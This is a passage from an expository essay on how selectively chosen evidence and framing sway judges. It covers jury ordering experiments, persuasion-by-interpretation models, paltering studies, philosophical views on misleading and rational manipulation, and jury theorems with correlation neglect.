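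| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same hundred statements, yet the conviction rate varied from 31 to 78 per cent depending on how each side's evidence was arranged. A party who can't leave anything out can still gain a lot by arranging her own evidence well, especially if the other side's is poorly arranged.

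Whatever their verdict, students were most confident when both sides' evidence came in story order. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and it fits poorly with their theory, which says that a second coherent story should make people less sure of the first. The result also suggests poor calibration, because these students split 59 to 41, so at least 41 per cent of them must have been wrong, whichever verdict was correct. Students who heard both sides in witness order were less confident but split almost the same way, 63 to 37, so story order raised confidence without bringing students closer to agreement.

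Someone who curates evidence can exploit the features that make a story convincing. *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) identifies these as coverage, coherence and uniqueness. A story has good coverage if it accounts for most of the evidence presented. It is coherent if it is plausible, doesn't contradict itself and isn't missing any important parts. It is unique if no other story is also coherent.

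Added context can raise confidence however the evidence was chosen. If the manager leaves out the letters of complaint, "a reliable supplier held up by a port strike" explains everything in the folder. The strike supplies a cause for the late deliveries, and without the complaints the colleague has little reason to think of another explanation. Adding detail can also make a story more convincing but less likely to be true. "The deliveries were late because of a strike" is a better story than "the deliveries were late", but it can't be more probable, because it also requires that a strike caused the delay.

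### A new reading of the same facts

In her note about the strike, the manager also tells her colleague which deliveries to disregard. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses this kind of persuasion, where an informed party changes how a judge interprets facts he can already see. Examples in the 2019 working paper include estate agents who attribute high prices to the local schools and traders who say that "this time is different".

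What the persuader supplies is a *model*, which specifies how probable the data would be in each possible state of the world. The judge compares the models he has been offered with his own default and adopts the one that best fits the data, given what he believed beforehand:

fit = sum, over all states, of (prior probability of the state × probability of the data in that state under the model)

Having chosen a model, he uses Bayes' rule as usual.

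In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts out thinking that any success rate θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the same rate applied to all five companies, the probability of this exact record is:

∫ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60 ≈ 0.017

With this prior, the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so the sixth company has a 4/7 chance, or about 57 per cent.

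Then someone who wants him to invest tells him that everything changed after the second company. On this account, the first two results come from one success rate and the last three from another, and the probability of the record is:

∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

This model fits five times better. It also makes the two failures irrelevant, so the estimated chance of another success rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the rate never changed, so the investor has abandoned the right answer after a comparison that looks like sound statistical practice.

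He has missed that the persuader saw the results before deciding where to put the break. She could have put it after the first, second, third or fourth company, and the record would have had a probability of 1/40, 1/12, 1/36 or 1/60. If all four positions were equally likely beforehand, the average probability is 0.038. The claim that the rate changed at some point therefore fits the record about 2.3 times better than a constant rate does. That is less than half the advantage that the persuader's version seems to have.

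He should also ask how often entrepreneurs change like this. If he initially put the chance of one such change at 10 per cent, the record should raise it to about 20 per cent. Averaging over all the possibilities, he should give the sixth company about a 61 per cent chance of success, slightly more than 57 per cent and much less than 80. The persuader searched for the best place to put a break, much as the speaker with the coin searched for three heads.

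#### What limits a persuasive interpretation

The more an interpretation changes the judge's mind, the less well it can fit the facts. If it raises the probability of some conclusion from p to q, it can't give the evidence a probability higher than p/q. The limit on the prosecutor's conviction rate has the same form. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, a player makes one free throw in a basketball game. Suppose one player in a million is the next LeBron James. An interpretation under which a single free throw raises that chance to one in two must give a successful free throw a probability of at most two in a million. Anyone who has watched basketball knows that ordinary players often make free throws, which explains the shot better.

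A surprising or erratic record is easier for a persuader to reinterpret, because the judge's own interpretation doesn't fit it well. A longer record can also help her, because she can claim that something changed at more points in it. So having all forty documents would not by itself protect the colleague. However, Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a large body of data with only one possible interpretation would limit the interpretations she could offer for the rest.

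Hearing from a rival persuader may not solve the problem either. Each persuader has a reason to offer an interpretation that fits the evidence better than the other's, so both are pushed towards interpretations that make the evidence look unsurprising. That gives the judge little reason to change his mind, and he may stay close to his initial view even when the evidence should have moved him. Someone who wants him to reach the truth may do best by offering a false interpretation that leads to the right conclusion, because he would reject the true one for a rival interpretation that fits better.

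All this assumes that judges can assess explanations but can't think of their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare them to a comedian's audience, who know whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it. Judges in the basic model also ignore the persuader's motives and have no opinion beforehand about which explanations are likely. The main conclusions still hold, though more weakly, when judges demand a better fit from biased persuaders, or average over several explanations as in the 61 per cent calculation. The jury experiment gives these theoretical results some support, since the same facts led to different verdicts, but the students had to work out much of the interpretation for themselves.

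#### An explanation ready for every result

In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who offers a judge several interpretations before knowing what evidence the judge will see. The judge then adopts one based on that evidence.

Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier is reliable and is about to check whether its latest delivery came on time. The manager offers him two ways to interpret the result. Under the first, a reliable supplier always delivers on time, and an unreliable one delivers on time half the time. Under the second, a reliable supplier puts emergencies first, so its routine deliveries are always late, while an unreliable supplier's routine deliveries are late half the time.

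If the delivery is on time, that result has a probability of 0.75 under the first interpretation and 0.25 under the second. He adopts the first, and his probability that the supplier is reliable rises to 2/3. If the delivery is late, the two probabilities are reversed, so he adopts the second interpretation, and his probability that the supplier is reliable again rises to 2/3.

A judge who uses Bayes' rule properly cannot expect evidence to raise his confidence whatever it shows, because his possible beliefs after seeing it must average to his prior, weighted by how likely he thought each result was. Suppose he is checking whether a supplier delivered on time. If he decides beforehand that lateness would indicate unreliability, a late delivery lowers his confidence in the supplier. But if he waits for the result and then picks whichever explanation fits, the delivery will count in the supplier's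 favour even if it was late.

### One small agreement at a time

Psychologists have also studied how people become committed through a series of small steps. In the *foot-in-the-door* technique, someone asks for a small favour first because a person who grants it may be readier to grant a larger one. In *low-balling*, someone gets agreement to an attractive offer and then reveals an added cost. Both techniques get people to comply with a request, which isn't the same as getting them to believe a conclusion, but an informed party could plausibly use them when presenting evidence.

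The manager might first ask her colleague to agree that punctuality matters more than price. She might then ask whether it would be fair to set aside the months of the strike, and whether the remaining deliveries look acceptable. Finally, she might ask him to draft a renewal letter, just to see how it would read. Each request is reasonable, but by the end he has helped justify renewing the contract and drafted the letter without having to weigh the whole case.

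A sequence like this can also hide how uncertain the conclusion is. Suppose the case for renewal needs five steps, and each is 90 per cent likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the colleague treats each step as settled once he agrees to it, he will end up feeling 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, because only the last step will still seem uncertain.

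There is some evidence that stating a view can strengthen it. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, asked people to predict sports results or other participants' preferences. Some also had to say how likely each possible outcome was, which earlier research suggested would make them less overconfident. Across ten studies, it usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Something similar may have happened to the football experts, who had already predicted the same game four times by the time they had seen all thirty measures. The football study alone can't separate the effect of more information from the effect of repeating a judgement.

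A judge can reasonably build on earlier conclusions, because he would never finish if he reopened every question at every step. But he goes wrong if he forgets how uncertain those conclusions were or won't revise them when he learns something new. If the colleague recommends renewal and then hears that the price is going up, he should ask what he would have recommended had he known about the increase from the start.

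### When context helps

Too little information can also impair judgement. If the port strike caused the late deliveries, a colleague who hasn't heard of it will blame the supplier for something outside its control. In three studies in *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013), people who gathered more information tended to make better estimates, though people who search harder may also be better at using what they find.

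The best evidence that confidence and accuracy can rise together comes from a forecasting tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed. Over three years, 2,860 people made almost half a million forecasts about 344 questions in world politics. Between the first month and the last, their average confidence rose from 59.0 to 76.4 per cent, and their accuracy rose from 57.0 to 76.1 per cent.

Those months involved different questions, so Moore and colleagues also tracked each question as its deadline approached. Confidence and accuracy still rose together, and confidence was always slightly higher. Forecasters did worst when they claimed to be certain. Such forecasts came true only 84 per cent of the time, and the early ones were especially unreliable.

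The tournament differed from the football study in several ways that could explain its better result. Forecasters knew that every forecast would receive a Brier score, and they got regular feedback. An hour of training in probability roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Forecasters also had to give a probability to every possible outcome. Moore and colleagues expected this to improve calibration, but the results of Hu and Simmons suggest that it may not explain the improvement.

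The information also differed. In the football study, later statistics probably repeated much of what earlier ones had revealed. As a political deadline approaches, forecasters learn new facts that bear directly on the answer, including that the event hasn't happened yet. The forecasters also chose what to read, so an informed party trying to sway them would have had to compete with every other source they could find.

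The theory of persuasion by interpretation offers a way to separate helpful context from steering. In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of a persuader's interpretation on the judge's results into two parts:

effect = (result with the true interpretation − result with his default) + (result with the persuader's interpretation − result with the true one)

The first part is called the information component and the second the framing component. The information component is positive if the judge misread the evidence in a way that mattered to his decision. The framing component can't be positive on average, because acting on the correct interpretation already gives the best expected result.

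One piece of context can contain both information and framing. If the strike delayed six of the ten late deliveries, an accurate note would lead the colleague to excuse those six. A vaguer note, also with no false statements, might lead him to excuse all ten. In the entrepreneur example, the investor's default was already correct, so the persuader's story added no information and its whole effect came from framing.

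Outside a model, we rarely know the true interpretation. But where past cases have known outcomes, a researcher could give the extra context to a random half of the judges, then compare the two groups' confidence and Brier scores to see whether the context raised confidence without improving judgement. Even if it did, that wouldn't establish that anyone had designed the context to have this effect, since the football statistics had much the same effect and nobody had chosen them to win an argument.

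Evidence that the informed party chose context deliberately to persuade would have to come from how she supplied it across many cases. One sign would be that she explained away late deliveries but never mentioned that the punctual ones fell in a quiet season. Another would be that she explained the same record differently to different people, since Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that tailored private messages give a persuader more power than a single public one. A third would be that she stopped adding background as soon as each colleague was ready to sign, much as the prosecutor designed his test to bring the court just to its threshold for conviction.

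A single case would prove little. An honest manager also spends more time explaining odd results than ordinary ones, because her colleague will ask about the odd ones. What she wrote when the explanation hurt her preferred supplier would be more revealing, as would an accurate draft note about the six deliveries that she had replaced with the vaguer one.

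## The difference between persuading and passing on evidence

Neither of the manager's two notes about the strike contains a false statement. The accurate one gives her colleague roughly the opinion of the supplier that the full delivery record would justify, but the vaguer one gives him a higher opinion than that.

*Evidence transfer* is communication that leaves the judge believing what the whole pool would support. A message transfers the evidence fully when:

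P(state | message) = P(state | pool)

Suppose a judge wants to know the state of something, such as whether a supplier is reliable. After receiving a message, he assigns a probability to that state. We can compare this with the probability he would reach, from the same starting point, if he saw the whole pool of evidence and reasoned correctly. Persuasion means choosing a message for its effect on what the judge believes or does, whether or not it brings his probability closer to the one he would reach with all the evidence.

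If the coin, which lands heads with a probability of either 2/3 or 1/3, comes up heads seven times in ten, the complete record gives odds of 16:1 that it is heads-biased, so the judge should put the probability of that at 0.94. He reaches the same figure if the speaker tells him only that seven of the ten flips were heads. She has left out the order of the flips, but the order doesn't affect the odds, so a speaker can sometimes pass on all the relevant evidence without disclosing everything she saw.

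A speaker who wanted the judge to bet on heads would send the same message, so nobody could tell from her words whether she was persuading or passing on evidence. The difference would appear if only three flips had come up heads. A speaker passing on the evidence would report the tails too, while a persuader might mention only the three heads.

A sincere speaker who means to tell the judge everything can also mislead him. Suppose flips 4, 6 and 9 were the only heads, and she reports them because she always reports every head. If the judge thinks she chose which three flips to report before seeing the results, he gives the wrong coin a probability of 0.89, when the full pool of flips supports 0.06.

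Passing on evidence doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the truth either. A coin biased towards heads lands heads three times or fewer in about one in fifty runs of ten flips. A judge who hears the full record of such a run will reasonably but wrongly believe that the coin isn't biased towards heads.

### What she would have said otherwise

We may not be able to tell from the words whether someone is persuading, so we need other signs. Four tests seem promising, and they give different results for the following two people.

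A lawyer is trying to get an insurance company to compensate a cyclist, who says a driver went through a red light. She has statements from seven witnesses. Four say the light was red and three say it was green. She sends the insurer the four statements that support her client and doesn't mention the others. The light was in fact red, but she doesn't know that and would have taken the case either way.

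A doctor recommends a drug for high blood pressure. She has read the trials and thinks the drug has an 80 per cent chance of doing her patient more good than harm. A few reports describe memory loss among people taking it. She believes these are coincidences and doesn't mention them, because she thinks they would frighten him out of a treatment he needs.

One test of whether an informed party is passing on evidence or persuading is whether they would have spoken differently if the evidence had been different. A doctor who is passing on evidence from drug trials would have recommended something else if the trials had gone badly. A lawyer who is arguing that a traffic light was red would have done so whatever the evidence showed.

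Yudkowsky illustrates this difference in *The Bottom Line* with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer sells his services to whichever owner bids more. He writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that this owner's box contains the diamond, then fills in the favourable signs above. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes first, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85 per cent chance of holding the diamond. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the boxes because it depends on the signs, whereas the arguer's depends on the bidding. The signs the arguer adds afterwards don't change that, though Yudkowsky allows that the bids might be related to what is in the boxes.

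The blogger dkl9 (2023) replies in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing argument is hard, and usually harder when the conclusion is false. Suppose a competent arguer can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a convincing case should raise a judge's probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.60. If the arguer tries and fails, the ratio is 10:40 and the probability should fall from 0.50 to 0.20. dkl9 points out that a judge who often finds arguments for false claims convincing is convinced by the wrong things. Such a judge could make a successful argument more informative by being harder to convince.

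The two positions are compatible. The arguer's conclusion shows only who paid for it, but the judge can learn more from the arguer's success in finding support for it. How much more depends on what the judge already knows. If he has examined both boxes and noticed every sign, he learns nothing from hearing the arguer list the signs.

The lawyer fits this pattern. Her conclusion was fixed, but if all seven witnesses had said the light was green, she would have had nothing to send.

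Someone can pass this test and still convey very little of the evidence. If a doctor recommends any drug that is more likely to help than to harm, her advice depends on the evidence, but her patient hears the same recommendation whether the chance that it will help is 51 per cent or 99. A doctor could also pass the test on one point and fail it on another, if she followed the trials faithfully when choosing a drug but kept quiet about side effects whatever the reports said.

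### Whether the method favours the truth

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the essayist Scott Alexander calls a method of persuasion an asymmetric weapon if it works better for the side that deserves to win. His example is logical debate in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, though he admits these conditions may never occur. Violence, rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric weapons. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. A side that relies on symmetric weapons can win only "by coincidence", for example because it has better film-makers.

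A method can rely only on true statements and still not be asymmetric. Alexander cites the economist Tim Harford's example of tobacco companies that funded accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

We can measure the asymmetry by comparing how often a method succeeds when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Suppose each witness independently has a two-thirds chance of getting the colour of the light right, and the lawyer needs four who say it was red. With seven witnesses, she can find four 83 per cent of the time if the light was red, but only 17 per cent of the time if it was green. With thirty witnesses, her chance of finding four is more than 99 per cent whichever colour it was, so four honest statements chosen from that pool are almost no evidence that the light was red.

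The doctor is both passing on evidence and persuading. Citing the trials works better for a good drug than for a bad one. Leaving out the frightening reports and sounding confident would help her just as much if the drug were dangerous.

But symmetric methods, which work equally well for true and false claims, can be essential for passing on evidence. A well-designed diagram could help sell a useless drug, but a patient may still need one to understand the trials. A clear explanation isn't suspect just because a dishonest person could have been equally clear.

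### Whether the influence survives disclosure

Another test is what would happen if the judge learned the reporting rule. The philosopher Hugh Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls a version of this the "sunlight test". He applies it to a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion and supports it with good reasons, but withholds a true fact because she fears it would mislead the listener. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* if the listener has no compelling reason to expect it. He argues that it is usually wrong, because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it and so can't consent to it.

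The doctor's silence looks like a case of this. If her patient knew she was holding back reports that might put him off, he would probably ask to see them. But Breakey considers doctors an ambiguous case. A patient can expect a medical expert to focus on the science, but because he has to give informed consent, he can also expect her to raise anything she thinks he would find relevant.

The lawyer does better, because people expect lawyers to leave out what hurts their clients. Suppose the insurer's claims handler begins at even odds. If he takes the four statements at face value, his odds that the light was red rise to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. If he learns that the lawyer had seven statements and sent every favourable one, he can infer the other three, and his probability falls to 0.67, which is what all seven support. Her selection then no longer inflates his confidence, but he still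 pays if his rule is to pay whenever a claim is more likely than not to be true.

The sunlight test also exposes a weakness in the definition of evidence transfer. Suppose the patient would overreact to the reports of memory loss and put the chance of benefit at 40 per cent. Without the reports he says 80 per cent, which is what the whole pool of evidence supports. Under the formula, the doctor has fully transferred the evidence even though she hid some of it. Breakey objects that a belief produced this way is fragile, because the patient doesn't understand the case against it. If he later reads about the reports, he may give up the drug and stop trusting his doctor. So the patient's probability should match what the evidence supports and also hold up when he learns what the doctor left out and why.

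Influence can also survive disclosure because people fail to account for the reporting rule. The participants in Enke's experiment knew how the computer chose which numbers to show, and many still averaged only the ones on the screen. So the test has to assume a judge who can use what he learns about the rule. Even that isn't enough, because the prosecutor steered a court that knew exactly how he had designed his investigation and reasoned correctly.

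### What the informed party is aiming at

Perhaps the most natural test for telling persuasion from passing on evidence is whether the informed party wants the judge to be accurate or to reach a particular verdict. The lawyer wants a particular verdict. The insurer reaches the right verdict, but only by luck and with far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

For an informed party who wants the judge to be accurate, the Brier score gives a precise target. The judge's expected score is best (lowest) when his probability equals the one the pool of evidence supports, which is the aim of evidence transfer. If the doctor's evidence supports 80 per cent and her patient believes 80 per cent, his expected score is 0.16. If she persuades him to believe 99 per cent, it worsens to about 0.20.

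Wanting someone to make the right choice is different from wanting his beliefs to be accurate. Suppose the evidence justifies 80 per cent confidence that a drug will help a patient, and he would take it whether he was 80 or 99 per cent confident. A doctor who cares only about his decision has no reason to keep his confidence at 80, and if she thinks he is wavering, she has a reason to raise it further. She could sincerely say that she wants him to make the right choice and still leave him overconfident.

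The doctor's sincerity doesn't protect her patient if she is wrong about the drug. Breakey points out that people who manage what others know have the same biases as everyone else, including a tendency to overrate their own judgement. By hiding the contrary evidence, she also loses the chance that he will notice something she missed. He might tell her that he already has trouble with his memory.

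An informed party who aims at accuracy may also withhold evidence. For example, courts often keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors, partly because jurors might give it too much weight. Philosophers discuss this as an example of *epistemic paternalism*, which roughly means managing someone's information for the good of their own beliefs. In Breakey's view, withholding this evidence isn't rational manipulation when jurors know that such rules exist.

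Aims are also hard to observe, and some selection has none, as when the manager prints whatever comes up first in her inbox.

### Misleading people with the truth

Many people think that avoiding false statements makes a moral difference. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, slides for a talk about statistics, Saul (2021) says she would be lying if she told people she was an expert on statistics, but would be misleading them with a true statement if she said she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel, hoping they would conclude that she was an expert.

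Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, collects similar pairs. A professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia could write a letter saying that she is mediocre. Or he could write only that her English is excellent and that she attended tutorials regularly, and let readers draw their own conclusions. The second letter is an extreme case of selective disclosure.

In a 2012 book, Saul argues that misleading someone is not in general morally better than lying to them. As Barber reconstructs her argument, the distinction could matter only because of a difference in outcome, motive or method. But the outcome and motive can be identical, and this difference in method matters no more than whether a murderer uses a gun or a knife.

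One reply, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler draws from Kant, is that listeners are responsible for their own inferences. A review of Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Saul's answer, which is that someone who walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show helps bring about his own mugging, but the mugger is no less to blame. The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because a misled listener has to form the false belief himself, whereas the walker doesn't have to do anything for the robbery to happen.

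Barber accepts that lying isn't a special category of wrong, but thinks method can matter. If he wants a neighbour's bicycle, it matters whether he asks for it or takes it in the night, even if he would get it either way. He suggests that the important category is dishonesty, which is wider than lying because it also covers what a speaker insinuates.

The measure of evidence transfer is the same for a lie and a misleading truth if they leave the judge with the same false belief. The deception-averse participants in the urn experiment may also have seen the two as alike, since every ball they avoided showing was genuine. But if a person misleads without lying, the judge has one extra defence. He can ask her a direct question. If she won't lie and the true answer would help her, she will give it, so an evasive reply should alarm him as much as silence does in the disclosure games.

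*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) studied paltering, its term for actively using true statements to create a false impression. In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students played the owner of land that was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. They negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers and planned to develop the land commercially. The instructions prompted the students to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, beginning with the true statement that they had only developed residential property before.

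| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Lowest price they would accept (average) | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between paltering (misleading someone with true statements) and lying could easily be due to chance. Before they learned the truth, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. So the sellers had asked the right question but mostly didn't notice when the buyer answered a different one. The buyers had been coached, and the student sellers may have been too polite to press a stranger, so professional negotiators might do better.

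Speakers are more comfortable paltering than lying. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people chose how to answer a buyer's question about a used car that had broken down twice. An honest answer gave them a 30 per cent chance of earning a bonus. Some could instead lie, which raised the chance to 80 per cent, and 55 per cent of them did. Others could palter, which raised it only to 60 per cent, and 71 per cent of them did.

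Palterers also rate their own honesty higher than their listeners do. In a study of 98 pairs negotiating online, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. The sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway. Asking informed parties whether they meant to mislead is therefore a poor way to find out.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21 per cent said they lied. This result needs more caution than the experiments. Researchers have questioned data in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the study's authors, and three of her four co-authors say in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she was involved in collecting data for the executive survey but not for any of the other studies. The fourth says he doesn't know.

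### When giving reasons is intrusive

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, the philosopher George Tsai (2014), who is not the Tsai of the football study, argues that giving someone reasons can wrong them even when the reasons are good. He says this can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. This objection differs from the earlier ones, which were that persuaders leave the judge with the wrong belief or hide how they produced it.

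Suppose the patient says he wants to think about the drug overnight. The doctor rings him that evening with the results of another trial, and again an hour later to check that he understood them. Everything she tells him is accurate and relevant, and it may bring his belief closer to what her evidence supports. He could still reasonably feel that she doesn't trust him to decide.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong here. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to George Tsai, agrees with him that rational persuasion isn't always respectful, but says that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, the doctor's calls would be fine if the patient had asked for them. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, like the rules about what jurors may hear. Galley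 (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, focuses instead on moral questions, and regards giving people reasons to change their minds as an essential way of recognising that they can reason.

These views are easier to reconcile in practice than in theory. The doctor could tell her patient that there are some reports of memory loss, explain why she doubts them, and ask whether he wants the details. He would then know what she had left out and could decide how much more to hear.

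### If all communication selects

Nobody can say everything, and the online essay *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* argues that whenever people speak, they shape what they say for purposes other than informing. Even someone who says only true things will more readily mention facts that make him look good than his most embarrassing secrets. If all communication is selective, persuading may seem no different from passing on evidence.

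People can select evidence in different ways. Suppose two speakers have each seen ten flips of a coin and can report only three. The first reports three heads whenever she has seen at least three. The second chooses the three flips that best represent all ten. She reports three heads if at least six of the ten were heads, three tails if at least six were tails, and a mix if the flips were evenly split.

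Both speakers may say that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. A judge who takes this at face value puts the probability of a heads-biased coin at 0.89 in either case. If he learns that the first speaker was looking for heads, he should drop to 0.59. If he learns the second speaker's rule, he should work out how often it would lead her to report three heads:

heads-biased coin: 46,464/59,049 ≈ 0.787

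tails-biased coin: 4,521/59,049 ≈ 0.077

The probability is then about 0.91, so knowing her rule makes him slightly more confident. Both speakers omitted seven flips, but only the first relied on him not knowing how she chose which flips to report.

The second speaker's report still doesn't give the judge all her evidence. He can't tell whether she saw six heads, which would support 0.80, or ten, which would make him almost certain. With so little space, she can only bring him close to the right answer.

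Breakey makes a similar allowance for time. If a persuader has only a few minutes, giving prominence to the points she thinks matter most isn't rational manipulation. The excuse gets weaker as the conversation goes on. A doctor who doesn't mention the memory loss in a ten-minute appointment may have run out of time, but if she sees the same patient every month for a year and never brings it up, she is choosing not to.

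The doctor also selects by deciding which question to answer. She might leave her patient with the right probability that the drug will lower his blood pressure, when he wanted to know whether it would make him too drowsy to drive. The formula can't be used to identify the right question, because it begins with a state that someone has chosen. But the patient knows what he came to find out, so he is more likely to notice this omission than one about side effects he has never heard of.

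## What happens when several judges depend on one source

If the manager doesn't want to rely on one colleague's opinion of the supplier, she can give the same folder to ten more people and count the votes. Agreement among several people is normally good evidence. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785 with a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest of its kind.

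Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. The last condition means that if we knew the right answer, learning how ten judges had voted wouldn't help us predict the eleventh judge's vote. Judges can violate this condition even if they each make up their own minds. When all three conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if eleven judges are each right 71 per cent of the time, at least six of them are right about 93 per cent of the time.

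### Eleven judges and one file

Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries rarely meet the independence condition. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror considers the same hair, and so would a thousand additional jurors.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence. The votes are therefore independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. A juror's competence is his chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, drawing the best conclusion from it without knowing the truth. Dietrich and List prove that if this chance is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal observer's conclusion as the jury grows. However, the majority's chance of reaching the truth only approaches the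 chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose eleven judges read one file that points the right way 80 per cent of the time, and each judge reads it correctly 85 per cent of the time. A judge can be right by reading a good file correctly or by misreading a misleading one:

each judge is right: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

Taken one at a time, these judges are exactly as good as the independent ones. But most of the eleven will read the file correctly 99.7 per cent of the time, so the majority is almost always right when the file is and wrong when it isn't:

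the majority is right: 0.80 × 0.997 + 0.20 × 0.003 ≈ 0.80

The next table gives the chance that an answer is right if everyone the manager asks agrees on it, starting from even odds.

| Judges, all agreeing | Independent errors | One shared file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 80% |

With a shared file, she learns almost nothing from anyone after the third judge.

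Sharing a file also makes strong agreement more common. At least nine of the eleven judges agree 78 per cent of the time if they share a file, compared with 34 per cent if their errors are independent. When judges agree this strongly, they are wrong one time in five if they share a file, but only about once in 800 cases if their errors are independent. A manager who takes a lopsided vote as a sign of accuracy will therefore be misled more often when the judges share a file.

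Unanimity still becomes rarer as the group grows. Out of a thousand judges, about 850 would vote as the file indicates and the rest would misread it. Dietrich and List show that in a very large jury, a vote split like this justifies the same confidence as a unanimous one. If a court starts from even odds, has only the file in this example, and convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95, no vote can justify a conviction. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a unanimous jury of ten million.

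Other kinds of dependence do less damage than shared evidence, which limits accuracy no matter how many jurors are added. In earlier models where jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought, a larger jury still approaches certainty, only more slowly, as long as the votes aren't too closely correlated.

That ceiling may be very low when an informed party has chosen the evidence. If the manager could have filled the folder with favourable documents whatever the supplier was like, eleven recommendations to renew do not change the probability that the supplier is good.

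More judges can even make things worse, because the theorem works in reverse when each judge is more likely than not to misread the evidence. If each colleague has only a 40 per cent chance of allowing properly for how she picked the documents, the chance that most of the eleven do so is about 25 per cent.

### Counting the same source twice

A person who hears several opinions can correct for a shared source if he notices it and knows what each opinion adds. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people do this when they have all the information they need. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each gave an independent and equally good estimate, so the best answer was the average of the four.

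One group saw the estimates of all four computers, A, B, C and D. The other saw A's estimate and three messages, each of which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's or D's. In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew A's estimate was 12, they could work out the other three and also reach 7.75. Someone who averages these four numbers instead gets 9.88, because this gives A's estimate five-eighths of the weight rather than a quarter.

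The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting. Enke and Zimmermann call this error *correlation neglect* and measure it on the scale that Enke used for hidden draws, from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). In the main version of the experiment, the median was 0.68 for people with overlapping messages and 0.05 for the others. The mistake cost participants almost half of what they could expect to earn for accuracy.

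As with the hidden draws, most people either corrected fully or not at all. Tripling the stakes led them to spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error. All had already passed a quiz in which they worked out the messages from the computers' estimates, so they understood how the overlap arose.

People seem to struggle mainly with noticing that the overlap matters. Correlation neglect disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two computers and a single averaged message, though this test was very easy because the message was itself the right answer. When they added two redundant messages, neglect rose by about a third of the scale, even though the right answer was still on the screen. A judge may therefore find a shared source harder to spot as more people repeat what it says.

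Comparing tasks with and without overlapping messages helped people. Participants who did both kinds scored a quarter of the scale lower, and most of them gave the right answer. Feedback from trading did not help much. In a market where people traded assets using the same kind of messages, they learned each asset's true value after every round, but prices still erred in the same direction as the repeated estimate.

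Double counting moves people's beliefs too far towards whatever the common source happened to produce. These errors cancel out on average when the source is as likely to be too high as too low, as computer A was. They no longer cancel out if an informed party chooses what everyone repeats. For example, a manager's colleagues might all mention the same glowing delivery report because she put it at the top of the folder.

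### When discussion returns to what everyone knows

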